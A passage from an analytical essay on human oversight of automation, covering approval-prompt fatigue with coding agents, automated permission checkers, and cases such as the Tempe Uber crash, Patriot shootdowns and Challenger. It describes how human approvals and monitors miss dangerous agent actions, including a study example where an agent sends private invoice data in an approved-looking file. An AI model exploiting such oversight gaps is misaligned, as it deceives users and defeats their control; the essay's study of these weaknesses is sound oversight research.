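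The experiment also favored the checker because the commands were clearly dangerous. The checker had missed 17 percent of real cases, which are often more ambiguous, and *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, found a considerably higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks. A checker that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent in this experiment, so the result means little without the separate finding that this checker blocks few harmless actions. Anthropic also sells the product that contains the checker. These are good reasons to doubt the exact size of the gap, but they probably don't explain all of it.

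### A year of prompts

Suppose that one agent action in 1,000 is dangerous and that a programmer receives 100 approval prompts a day. Both numbers are assumptions, and the true rate of dangerous actions surely varies a lot with the work. On average, the programmer meets one dangerous prompt every ten working days, among 999 harmless ones. In a working year of 250 days, there are 25,000 prompts, of which 25 are dangerous. If the rates from Anthropic's experiment applied, the results would be roughly:

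| Who checks | Share caught | Caught in a year | Missed in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers early in a session | 17 percent | 4 | 21 |
| Testers on average | 13.6 percent | 3 | 22 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5 percent | 1 | 24 |
| Automated checker | 89 percent | 22 | 3 |

Reading every prompt carefully, at ten seconds each, takes the programmer 17 minutes a day, or nearly three hours for every dangerous prompt that appears. This is worthwhile if a mistake could delete a customer database, but not if the worst outcome is a deleted scratch folder. A programmer who learns to skim while the agent works on a practice copy may keep skimming when it moves to a live system, because the prompts are of the same kind.

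A checker could also make the remaining prompts less tedious. If it wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions, the rate Anthropic measured on its own staff's work, it would stop about 100 harmless actions a year along with the 22 dangerous ones. A programmer who reviewed only those would see one prompt every two days, and 18 percent of them would be dangerous instead of 0.1 percent. The research on rare targets suggests people would spot a much larger share of the dangerous actions at that rate. But the programmer would never see the three dangerous actions the checker missed.

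### Why people reject plans more often than prompts

The 97 percent approval rate for Claude Code's prompts does not by itself show that users are inattentive. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected only that one would approve 99.9 percent. Anthropic reported a 93 percent approval rate when it introduced auto mode, so the rejection rate may have fallen from 7 to 3 percent within months. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have improved, or the two figures may cover different groups of users.

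The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, compared with 3 percent of its individual prompts, so they evidently don't approve everything it submits. But people often reject a plan just to ask for a better one, and a plan can be unsuitable without being dangerous, so the difference in rejection rates doesn't measure how closely they read each.

Plans also give people more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of file changes give reviewers the most information, while the most common kind of prompt, a raw command on a single line, gives them the least. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 user reports. Automatic approval played a part in 80 reports and uninformative prompts in 31.

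Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much it helps to have better information. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later requests permission to send the auditor a file called report.csv, which it has filled with the raw invoice data that the user wanted to keep private. Because the recipient is approved and the filename looks ordinary, the user could not detect this from the prompt, however carefully they read it.

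Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays:

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55 percent | 92 percent | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43 percent | 90 percent | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's limits and a full log | 33 percent | 88 percent | 39 seconds |
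| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24 percent | 86 percent | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but with 20 people per display, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the short description, these volunteers blocked 45 percent of unsafe requests, against 13.6 percent for Anthropic's testers. We would expect such a gap if rarity and repetition matter, since half of the volunteers' requests were unsafe and each person saw at most 12, plus two for practice. But the tasks and people also differed, and the volunteers knew their job was to review requests.

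Explicit approval is weak evidence that someone has considered an action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of agent actions. They explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the user had asked for as those actions came up. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, and found that their scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. They warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired. A system that learned from such approvals would treat careless ones as permission for later actions.

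### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and reported on it in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

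The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could no longer prevent a crash, and relied on the operator instead. The Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.

The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. That evening she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same section of road earlier in the trip. She looked up about one second before the crash and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react in time to prevent the crash.

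Seventy-three trips are weak evidence that a car is reliable, though they can feel like plenty. Even if the operator had never needed to intervene, the failure rate could still be as high as about 4 percent per trip, by the rule of three. Operators also told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing where they shouldn't. Encounters that ended safely may have made the car seem more dependable than it was.

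Uber's own decisions made a lapse more likely and more dangerous. When the operator began her training in 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record how the software behaved. That autumn Uber gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A new tablet made the recording easier, but the operator now had to look away from the road to use it. The NTSB points out that a second person could also have spotted the danger and would have reminded the operator of her duties.

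A camera in the car filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. She had no disciplinary record, and Uber had rewarded her performance in the last quarter of 2017. She was relying on the car, and Uber was similarly relying on a clean record that it had hardly checked.

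The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and says operators are more likely to become complacent as automation gets better. But streaming a television show was also a deliberate breach of the rules, and one crash can't show whether she would have watched the road more closely in a less reliable car. The 18 other violations do suggest the problem was not limited to her.

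Uber put a second person back in each car when it resumed testing that December. It also installed a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds.

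## Can early delegation teach people to supervise well?

Early delegation can teach people to supervise a machine, but mainly when they see it fail, and they tend to learn to catch only the kind of failure they saw. The Uber operator in Tempe had completed her route 73 times and still took her eyes off the road. But in laboratory experiments, people who saw an automated aid fail early on were much better at catching its next mistake.

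The case for starting with low-stakes work is that people can learn an autonomous system's weaknesses from minor mistakes instead of ones that hurt someone.

Knowing where an agent tends to make errors can help a supervisor more than extra checking. Suppose an agent makes 40 errors in 1,000 actions, and 30 of them are among its 100 database commands. A programmer who checks 400 actions at random will catch about 16 errors. A programmer who has learned to check only the database commands will catch 30 with a quarter as many checks. If experienced people check less for this reason, the drop in checking is a sign of skill.

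### More automatic approval and more interruptions

The best evidence from everyday use is Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval, in which no action waits for the user, in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with about ten sessions.

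Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and requiring people to approve every action would slow them down without necessarily making anyone safer.

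Anthropic's own staff did the opposite, intervening less often as the agent improved, which may also have been sensible. But if both a rise and a fall in interventions can reflect good supervision, we can't judge supervision by counting interventions.

Data from Anthropic's public interface, which other companies use to build their own agents, are less encouraging. There was some human involvement in 87 percent of agent actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 percent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes detected a person who wasn't there. One might expect the opposite pattern if people focused on where the agent was most likely to fail. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come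 disproportionately from experienced users. Complex tasks also don't necessarily have high stakes, since a badly written compiler may harm nobody.

### Other reasons for the rise in interruptions

People who approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing it. Once they turn the prompts off, they have to interrupt. Some of the rise would therefore happen even if nobody became a better supervisor. Suppose people interrupt in a fixed share *a* of turns when they approve each action and a fixed share *b* when they don't. If sessions of both kinds have equally many turns, Anthropic's figures require

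0.8*a* + 0.2*b* = 5 percent

0.6*a* + 0.4*b* = 9 percent

The solution is *a* = 1 percent and *b* = 21 percent. With a gap that wide, the change of setting would explain the whole rise. If the rates were 3 and 13 percent, the change would raise interruptions from 5 to 7 percent, which is half of the rise.

The experienced users are also an unusual group. Anthropic counted only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. Suppose half of all newcomers interrupt in 1 percent of turns and the other half in 9 percent, an average of 5 percent. If everyone in the first half stops using the tool, the average rises to 9 percent even though nobody interrupts more often. Real departures surely don't divide users this neatly, but they could account for part of the rise. Anthropic adds that experienced users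 may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

Many interruptions are unrelated to catching errors. Anthropic had a model sort 500,000 of them by cause. About 32 percent supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17 percent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14 percent, the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Even a count of corrections would leave out the errors that nobody noticed. Anthropic could count the misses in its experiment with 1,053 testers because it knew which command was dangerous, but nobody has that information in everyday use.

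Some of the supervision may have passed to the agent itself. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it does so more often than people interrupt it. A user who waits for these questions has delegated part of the oversight to the agent. The questions are useful if Claude Code stops at the right moments, but Anthropic says it may not.

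### Delegation traces

A more useful record would connect the scope of what people delegate with how they check the work and how they recover control if something goes wrong. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) proposes building such a record, called a delegation trace, from ordinary events on a computer, such as assigning part of a task to an AI system, opening the evidence behind its answer, editing the answer or going back to manual work. The trace would also include the time pressure, the stakes and how competent the person believes the system to be.

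Two programmers with identical interruption counts could leave very different traces:

| | First programmer | Second programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Changes to a payment system | Changes to a payment system |
| Checking | Reads the code that handles refunds | Reads the agent's summary |
| Recovery | Stops the agent when it removes a limit on refunds, and restores the limit | Stops the agent because it has been slow, then lets it continue |
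| Interruptions | 1 | 1 |

Chiatti and colleagues have not yet built the system. They base their case for it partly on a study of 56 students, most of them in computer science, who judged AI answers to seven questions about short videos. After each answer, the students said whether they would refuse the AI's help with a similar task, use it but check the result, or hand the task over completely. After adjusting for trust, the odds of choosing more delegation rose by 22 percent with each task, making them about 3.3 times as high at the seventh task as at the first. Trust showed no such trend.

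The students may have been learning, growing comfortable or getting tired, and their choices had no consequences. But even when they gave the AI a high trust rating, they chose to check its work or refuse its help 79 percent of the time.

A trace records what a person did but not which errors they should have found. Chiatti and colleagues suggest feeding wrong answers into the task, which would supply the missing comparison. To test early delegation, an experimenter could assign programmers at random to three groups:

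- one starts on low-stakes work with an agent that sometimes fails;
- one starts on the same work with an agent that never fails;
- one goes straight to high-stakes work.

All three groups would then supervise the same high-stakes work, with the same planted errors. If early delegation teaches supervision, the programmers who saw failures should catch more errors than those who went straight to high-stakes work, even if they check less. If it leads to overtrust, they should catch fewer. Comparing the two low-stakes groups would show whether seeing failures matters or only familiarity does.

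The score should weight each error by the harm it would cause. If nine of ten planted errors would cost $100 each and the tenth would cost $10,000, someone who finds only the nine smaller ones has caught 90 percent of the errors but let through about 92 percent of the damage.

### Practising with a machine that fails

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports a small experiment comparing people who had seen an automated aid fail with people who hadn't. In it, 23 engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. The aid sounded an alarm when something broke and named the fault, and the students could call up the system's readings to check it. They had already practised finding faults by hand, and the researchers warned them all that the aid could fail. In practice with the aid, it missed two of ten faults for one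 group and caught all ten for the other.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. 18 percent of the students who had practised with failures overlooked it, as did 80 percent of those who had only received the warning. The students who had seen failures also called up more readings while everything seemed normal, about 19 a minute compared with 14 for the others.

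When the aid missed another fault later in the test, 18 percent of the first group and 22 percent of the second overlooked it too. Experiencing one failure seems to have taught the second group what the warning had not. This supports the idea that people learn from a machine's mistakes, and it is a good reason to have the first mistake happen during training, since the first missed fault on a real spacecraft could kill the crew.

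The training did not help with a different kind of mistake. At the end, the aid raised an alarm correctly but named the wrong fault, and 74 percent of students followed its advice, with almost no difference between the groups. Most of them hadn't checked all the relevant readings, but about a fifth had called up all the readings needed to tell that the aid was wrong and still followed it.

An earlier experiment from the same laboratory found the reverse. Practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more thoroughly, but it did not make them watch more closely when the aid was silent. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function. By the same reasoning, a programmer who has caught many bugs in an agent's code may have learned little about spotting an email the agent addressed to the wrong person.

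*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports a larger experiment on whether the effect of an early failure lasts. The 88 students used a similar aid, and for half of them its first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. Among students who had seen the early failure, 4.5 percent followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4 percent of the others. The early failure also had a small effect on checking, which lasted through two hours of work. Students who had seen it looked at 97 percent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 percent for the others.

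The length of the successful run did not significantly affect whether students followed the wrong advice. Of the students who had seen no earlier failure, 6 of 22 followed it after five correct diagnoses and 3 of 22 after twenty. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the overtrust hypothesis, in which every success makes people a little more careless, though the numbers are too small to rule it out.

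The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic. It concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency, even in experts, and that training and instructions cannot prevent people from following bad automated advice. The two experiments are compatible with much of this, because practice with a machine that always works differs from practice with one that fails, and failure training reduced some errors without eliminating them. However, both experiments lasted only a few hours, tested students who had just learned to do the job by hand, and did not move them to riskier work. They show that people can learn from early failures, but not that this learning carries over to a different task.

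### Patriot after 1991

The US Army's experience with Patriot shows how an organisation can draw the wrong lesson from a machine's early record. Patriot is an air defence system that can fire at aircraft and missiles with an operator's approval or automatically. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with the system since the late 1970s, recounts its history in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Engineers had adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else it could hit by mistake. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where aircraft fly, so the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode.

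In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for a person to manage each step, so Patriot crews switched to automatic mode. According to Hawley, the Army was so pleased with Patriot after the war that it grew complacent and relied on automatic mode without good reason. It staffed the system with less experienced crews and cut their training. Hawley described the dangers in a 1992 paper but could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

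The record from 1991 was a poor basis for that trust. Outside scientists disputed how many Scuds Patriot had hit. The record also mostly concerned ballistic missiles, so it provided little evidence of whether the computer could tell an allied aircraft from an enemy missile. There were even reports of near misses in 1991 in which it had confused the two.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes how the Patriot air defense system shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 24 March, its computer classified a British Tornado as a radar-seeking missile. The equipment that lets friendly aircraft identify themselves should have prevented this, but it worked badly, as it had in many exercises. The system was set to fire only with human approval, but the operator gave that approval and the Tornado's crew was killed.

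Commanders then put the launchers on standby so that people could check before anything fired. On 2 April, probably because of radio interference, the computer reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so one fired as soon as its launcher was ready. The interceptor apparently found no missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot. The officer either didn't know how the added human check interacted with the automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

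These were two of the 11 Patriot engagements in the war, or 18 percent. But 60 batteries were operating while allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so Patriot had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. A crew could therefore watch it classify aircraft correctly day after day and still learn little about the rare case in which it would be wrong.

An Army investigation criticised the Patriot community for "trusting the system without question", and the Army's board of inquiry faulted training that relied on "rote drills" instead of critical thinking. Hawley recommends that crews build trust gradually, situation by situation, and practise on difficult cases that show them when to doubt the machine. Patriot crews got too little of this kind of experience, even though the Army had worked with the system for years.

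Patriot is therefore good evidence that success can lead to overtrust, but weaker evidence about starting with low-stakes tasks, since shooting down missiles was never low-stakes. Scharre also draws on Hawley's research, so their accounts are not independent. *Machine Failing (2024)* puts more weight on flaws in how the military buys systems and develops software, and applies the same explanation to the *Vincennes* disaster of 1988. Better-trained crews might have noticed that the Tornado was misidentified, but better equipment would have made fewer such errors in the first place.

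### Aegis and the *Vincennes*

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare Patriot with the US Navy's Aegis to show that two organisations can supervise similar machines very differently:

| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Official preference | Automatic mode by default, in guidance from 2002 | Decisions by people |
| Identifying a target | Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system | Several qualified sailors take part, and can do the work by hand |
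| Training | Rote drills | Warnings that identification equipment may be faulty |

An Aegis crew aboard USS *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, although on this comparison the Navy's stricter arrangements should have produced better supervisors. Kahn and colleagues report that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. The crew were fighting Iranian boats at the time, had received warnings of an attack that weekend, and knew that an Iraqi jet had hit USS *Stark* the year before.

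The Patriot operator accepted a wrong identification, while the *Vincennes* crew failed to take in a correct one. Supervisors therefore have to learn not only to doubt a machine but also to recognise when it is right, under stress and with very little time. A supervisor trained only on the machine's failures might become too ready to overrule it.

Kahn and colleagues take the *Vincennes* as proof that sceptical training can fail, but their evidence that the Navy gave such training beforehand is weaker than it looks. The Navy manual they quote dates from 1991, three years after the disaster, so its warnings may have been a response to what happened. The manual also includes the instruction that if an aircraft doesn't identify itself and time is short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy", which would not reliably protect an airliner. The comparison also covers too few accidents, in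 surroundings too different, to show which service supervised better overall.

Accounts differ on whether the Army learned from its failures with Patriot. Scharre wrote in 2016 that it had corrected the problems behind the shootdowns. Hawley was less satisfied a year later. Crews now accepted that the system could be wrong, and trainers used cases like the 2003 shootdowns to teach them to question its identifications. But the Army had not made training much longer, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became fully proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews still made similar mistakes, particularly when events did not follow the script.

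## Does autonomy creep, and what drives each step?

Autonomy does creep, but cases that fit a strict definition of creep are rare. Among bomb disposal robots, drones, factory robots and coding agents, only coding agents come close, and only until August 2026. In the military cases, jamming, staff shortages and the speed of attacks would probably have led to much of the same delegation even without the earlier steps.

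### A test that a case can fail

Almost any growth in delegation looks like creep in hindsight, so the claim needs conditions that a real case might not meet. Creeping autonomy requires all three of these:

1. **Small steps.** Each step changed one thing a little, for example by adding a task or dropping an approval.
2. **No decision on the total.** People may have decided on each step, but nobody responsible for the whole ever considered where the steps had led.
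3. **An end point that people would have refused.** The people in charge at the start would have said no if someone had offered them the final arrangement.

Usage records can show whether the first condition holds. For the second, a single plan or order that names the end point is enough to disprove the claim. The third is the hardest to check because it concerns what people would have said years ago, and old rules and recorded refusals are often the only evidence. But a programmer in 2021 would have refused to leave an AI system working on a project overnight because the systems of the time couldn't do it. If the same programmer would have agreed after hearing an accurate description of a 2026 agent, their change of mind was a response to a better machine. The condition should therefore count only refusals that such a description would not have changed.

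Planned expansion fails the second condition. Sharkey's *Killing Made Easy* quotes a US Air Force plan for unmanned aircraft covering 2009 to 2047. Autonomous operation would begin with tasks such as take-off, landing and refuelling. People would later move "on the loop", and advances in AI would let the aircraft make combat decisions. The Air Force wrote down this outcome in advance, though an outsider watching it over several decades might well call it creep.

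Reusing a machine for a new purpose usually fails the first condition, because the change happens all at once. SOFX's *Army's New Robotics Hub Seeks Dual-Role UGV for Resupply and Casualty Evacuation* describes the Hunter Wolf, a ground robot that can carry 2,800 pounds of supplies. At an American exercise in April 2026, soldiers used it for transport, and a separate version carried a remotely operated heavy machine gun. Adding the gun greatly raises the stakes but doesn't change how independently the robot operates.

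### Scoring four histories

| Machine | Small steps? | No decision on the total? | Refused at the start? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb disposal robots | No, they became weapons in one step | No, the US Army ordered and certified SWORDS | Unclear | Reuse |
| Attack drones in Ukraine | Yes, from steering to holding a target to searching | Doubtful, since Ukraine has a rule on final targeting and Russia's decisions are unknown | Yes for Ukraine, on paper; unknown for Russia | Unproven |
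| Factory robots | Yes, as measured limits replaced fences | No, standards bodies set the conditions, though sometimes late | Probably not, given modern sensors | Mostly planned |
| Coding agents | Yes, one permission at a time | Yes, until August 2026 | Plausible | Closest match |

Coding agents score highest because users added allow-rules one by one and nobody had to approve the combined set. Some of those steps were larger than they looked because many of the rules were very broad. There is little evidence on the third condition. Anthropic originally required approval for safety reasons, which suggests that it would have refused the later arrangement as a default, but nobody asked early users what they would accept.

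The second condition stopped holding when Anthropic changed the default, because that was an explicit decision about the agent's overall independence. Some customers had already made such a decision themselves. Anthropic reports that the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks, and that Garner Health made it the default for all 550 employees.

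### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* is the best-known account of how an organisation drifts into danger without deciding to. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. Vaughan blames the launch on a mistake rather than misconduct, and calls the process behind it the normalisation of deviance. People depart from a standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard, from which they depart again.

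*A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers had found erosion on the shuttle's main O-rings after 14 of the 24 missions before the Challenger disaster, including nine of the last ten. NASA classed the seals as a part whose failure would probably destroy the shuttle or kill its crew, yet it repeatedly waived the resulting restriction on launching. Engineers had also tried repairs, such as a heat-resistant putty, which seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says that NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

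By the rule of three, 24 shuttle flights without a disaster are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 12 percent per flight. That figure applies only to similar flights. The engineers had no tests showing that the seals worked below 12 °C, and the forecast for Challenger's launch was −1 °C.

NASA reviewed the evidence before launches, but it compared each one with the launches before it instead of with the original standard. The same method could carry a programmer a long way. Suppose someone lets an agent run unattended for five minutes, and each month accepts runs 10 percent longer than the month before. After two years the limit is

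5 × 1.1²⁴ ≈ 49 minutes

although no single month's increase was large enough to worry about.

The evidence from outside delegation describes this mechanism in detail but is a weak guide to how often it occurs. One analysis that Sedlar and colleagues cite found that NASA staff reported fewer anomalies as missions went on before the loss of *Challenger*, and again before the loss of *Columbia* in 2003, probably because they had come to see the anomalies as normal. *Columbia* was lost to falling insulation foam, which engineers had seen on at least 30 earlier missions. But most of the 33 papers in Sedlar and colleagues' review are conceptual. Case studies also tend to start from a disaster and work backwards, so they leave out organisations that were right to relax a rule and had no accident.

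Normalization of deviance requires a standard that people can deviate from. Uber, for example, banned phones in its test cars, and some operators broke the ban. But a programmer who writes a broad allow-rule is using the product as its makers designed it to be used, so the word "deviance" doesn't fit well.

In software too, success without harm may not be the only reason people loosen oversight. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents. Hearing about trouble evidently doesn't make people careful by itself. But the survey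 was done only once, so it can't show whether anyone had been more careful before.

### Path dependence

Economists call an outcome path-dependent when early choices helped produce it by making some later options easier to choose than others. In the textbook example, Paul David argued in 1985 that the QWERTY keyboard survived because so many typists had trained on it. In 1990, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the evidence that its main rival was any better. Even in a case this simple, it is hard to prove that people are stuck with an inferior choice.

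Existing equipment can clearly make the next step cheaper. Engineers could build SWORDS quickly because the TALON already existed. Having a fleet of working robots is a sound reason to consider another use for them. This differs from the sunk cost fallacy, which means continuing with something because of money that can't be recovered, such as money spent on a failed prototype.

Armies are prone to the sunk cost fallacy but can overcome it. In 2025 the US Army stopped production of the M10 Booker, a light tank with a human crew, after acquiring more than 80. Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll called the purchase "a classic example of sunk cost fallacy", according to Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition*.

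### Small requests and slippery slopes

Agreeing to a small request can make people more likely to agree to a larger one. In a 1966 experiment, the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving on their front lawns. About 17 percent of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76 percent of those who had already accepted a tiny sign on the same subject. Later reviews of many such experiments found a much smaller average effect, and some experiments found none.

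The effect may not carry over to approval prompts. A householder might agree to a request to avoid disappointing the person at the door, but a user has no such reason to approve a prompt. Claude Code's users also reject whole plans, which are much larger requests, far more often than single actions. If approving small requests made people more willing to approve large ones, we would expect them to reject fewer plans.

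Philosophers distinguish two kinds of slippery-slope argument. The first is that there is no principled place to stop. If software may steer a drone for the last 500 metres, why not for 501? This shows only that any limit will be somewhat arbitrary. Speed limits are too, and drivers can still obey them. The second kind is causal, and holds only if taking one step is likely to lead people to take the next. Even likely steps can add up to an unlikely outcome. If each of four steps has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the chance that all four happen is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent.

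A causal slippery-slope argument also needs a mechanism by which one step leads to the next. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh described several in 2003, including first steps that make the next one easier, first steps that change people's attitudes, and changes too small for anyone to bother opposing. Much of his list describes path dependence and normalisation in political terms.

Singer describes a causal slippery slope in weapons, where each step toward autonomy helps bring about the next. Officers promise to keep people in the loop, then make an exception for robots that have lost contact, then another for robots that return fire. By 2009 manufacturers were selling robots that could automatically point a laser at a sniper, and one officer remarked that a bullet could follow the same line. Singer also quotes the editor of Air Force Magazine, who expected that a record of hitting the right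 targets would lead people to trust the machines.

But Singer's own evidence makes this look less like creep. A 2005 report by the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, subtitled "Taking the Human Out of the Loop", suggested that autonomous robots would be normal on the battlefield within 20 years. In 2007 the Army asked for proposals for a system capable of "fully autonomous engagement without human intervention". A study or a request for proposals doesn't authorise a weapon, so this is weaker evidence than a decision to adopt full autonomy would be. Still, parts of the military were openly considering full autonomy while others denied that it would come.

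Trusting a robot with one task does not always lead people to accept more autonomy. Colonel Lee Fetterman thought highly of the PackBot he had used to search caves and buildings in Afghanistan, but Sharkey quotes him as saying, "Men should decide to kill other men, not machines."

### Pressures that would act anyway

The rival explanation is that the same factors drive both early and late steps. If jamming, scarce operators, fast attacks, cost and competition all favour delegation, people will delegate more over time even if no step makes the next one easier.

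The need to save staff can create strong pressure for more autonomy. The US Army once planned for a team of two soldiers to supervise ten ground robots. Singer reports that asking one person to control two drones instead of one cut performance by an average of 50 percent. If each drone does half as well, two drones achieve no more than one, so the army saves staff only if the drones need less control. Sharkey adds that remotely operated machines cost more to build and need many people to support them.

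Danger also drives delegation. In the worst sectors of the Ukrainian front, people carrying supplies faced a 70 to 90 percent chance of death or injury, according to Robot Today's *FUTURE WARFARE*, so commanders needed little evidence that robots worked before trying one. Software firms face commercial pressure instead. Anthropic says that users of auto mode on its business plans complete about 25 percent more pull requests, or proposed code changes. These users chose auto mode and may already have been more productive, but a competing firm that believes the figure still has a reason to adopt it.

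The two explanations can both be right. Sedlar and colleagues list production pressure among the main themes in research on normalised deviance. Pressure could lead an organisation to take a risk, and it could then keep taking the risk because no accident has followed.

### Which observation would separate them?

Seeing that later steps usually follow earlier ones isn't enough, because a common cause produces the same pattern. Suppose that half of 100 drone units face heavy jamming. Jamming makes units more likely to automate navigation and more likely to automate the choice of target, but neither affects the other:

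| Share that automate target choice | Automated navigation first | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy jamming | 24 of 40 (60 percent) | 6 of 10 (60 percent) |
| Little jamming | 1 of 10 (10 percent) | 4 of 40 (10 percent) |
| All units | 25 of 50 (50 percent) | 10 of 50 (20 percent) |

In the bottom row, automating navigation seems to make units two and a half times as likely to automate targeting, but it makes no difference among units under the same pressure. A test of whether the sequence matters should therefore compare groups that face equal pressure but have different histories. The sequence matters if the group that took the earlier step is still more likely to take the later one.

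Drone units that switch to fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect, provide another test. If jamming was the reason they automated the final approach, they should have their pilots fly it again. If path dependence is at work, they'll keep using the software because they've already bought it and trained with it.

The limited evidence from weapons favours the common-cause explanation. Navies let torpedoes and guns choose targets without first building a record on harmless tasks, and Ukrainian units tried armed robots at about the same time as supply robots. SWORDS is the main exception, because both its parts and the idea for it came from the earlier robot.

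The evidence on programmers is more mixed. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) surveyed 448 developers on how much independence they would accept from AI on particular tasks. Developers with more AI experience accepted more independence, as did those more comfortable with risk. Years of building software made no detectable difference. The link with AI experience is consistent with early use leading to more delegation, but pressure from employers to use AI could also produce both the experience and the acceptance.

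Wu and colleagues asked developers how much independence they gave agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6 percent of the variation, and differences between kinds of work for only 2.1 percent. Most of the rest could reflect individual developers treating particular kinds of work differently, or measurement error. Averages can therefore mislead, because a firm's agents could become more independent after it hired bolder developers, even if no individual developer had changed.

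An experiment could test whether small steps themselves lead to more autonomy or whether a common cause, such as deadlines, drives both. A software company could randomly assign new users either to keep every approval prompt for a month or to receive a series of offers to drop one kind of prompt at a time. It would then offer both groups the option to let the agent run unattended. If small steps make people more willing to take a larger one, the second group should accept more often. If deadlines alone explain the pattern, the groups should accept equally often, because they face the same deadlines.

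### The cancelled Robotic Combat Vehicle

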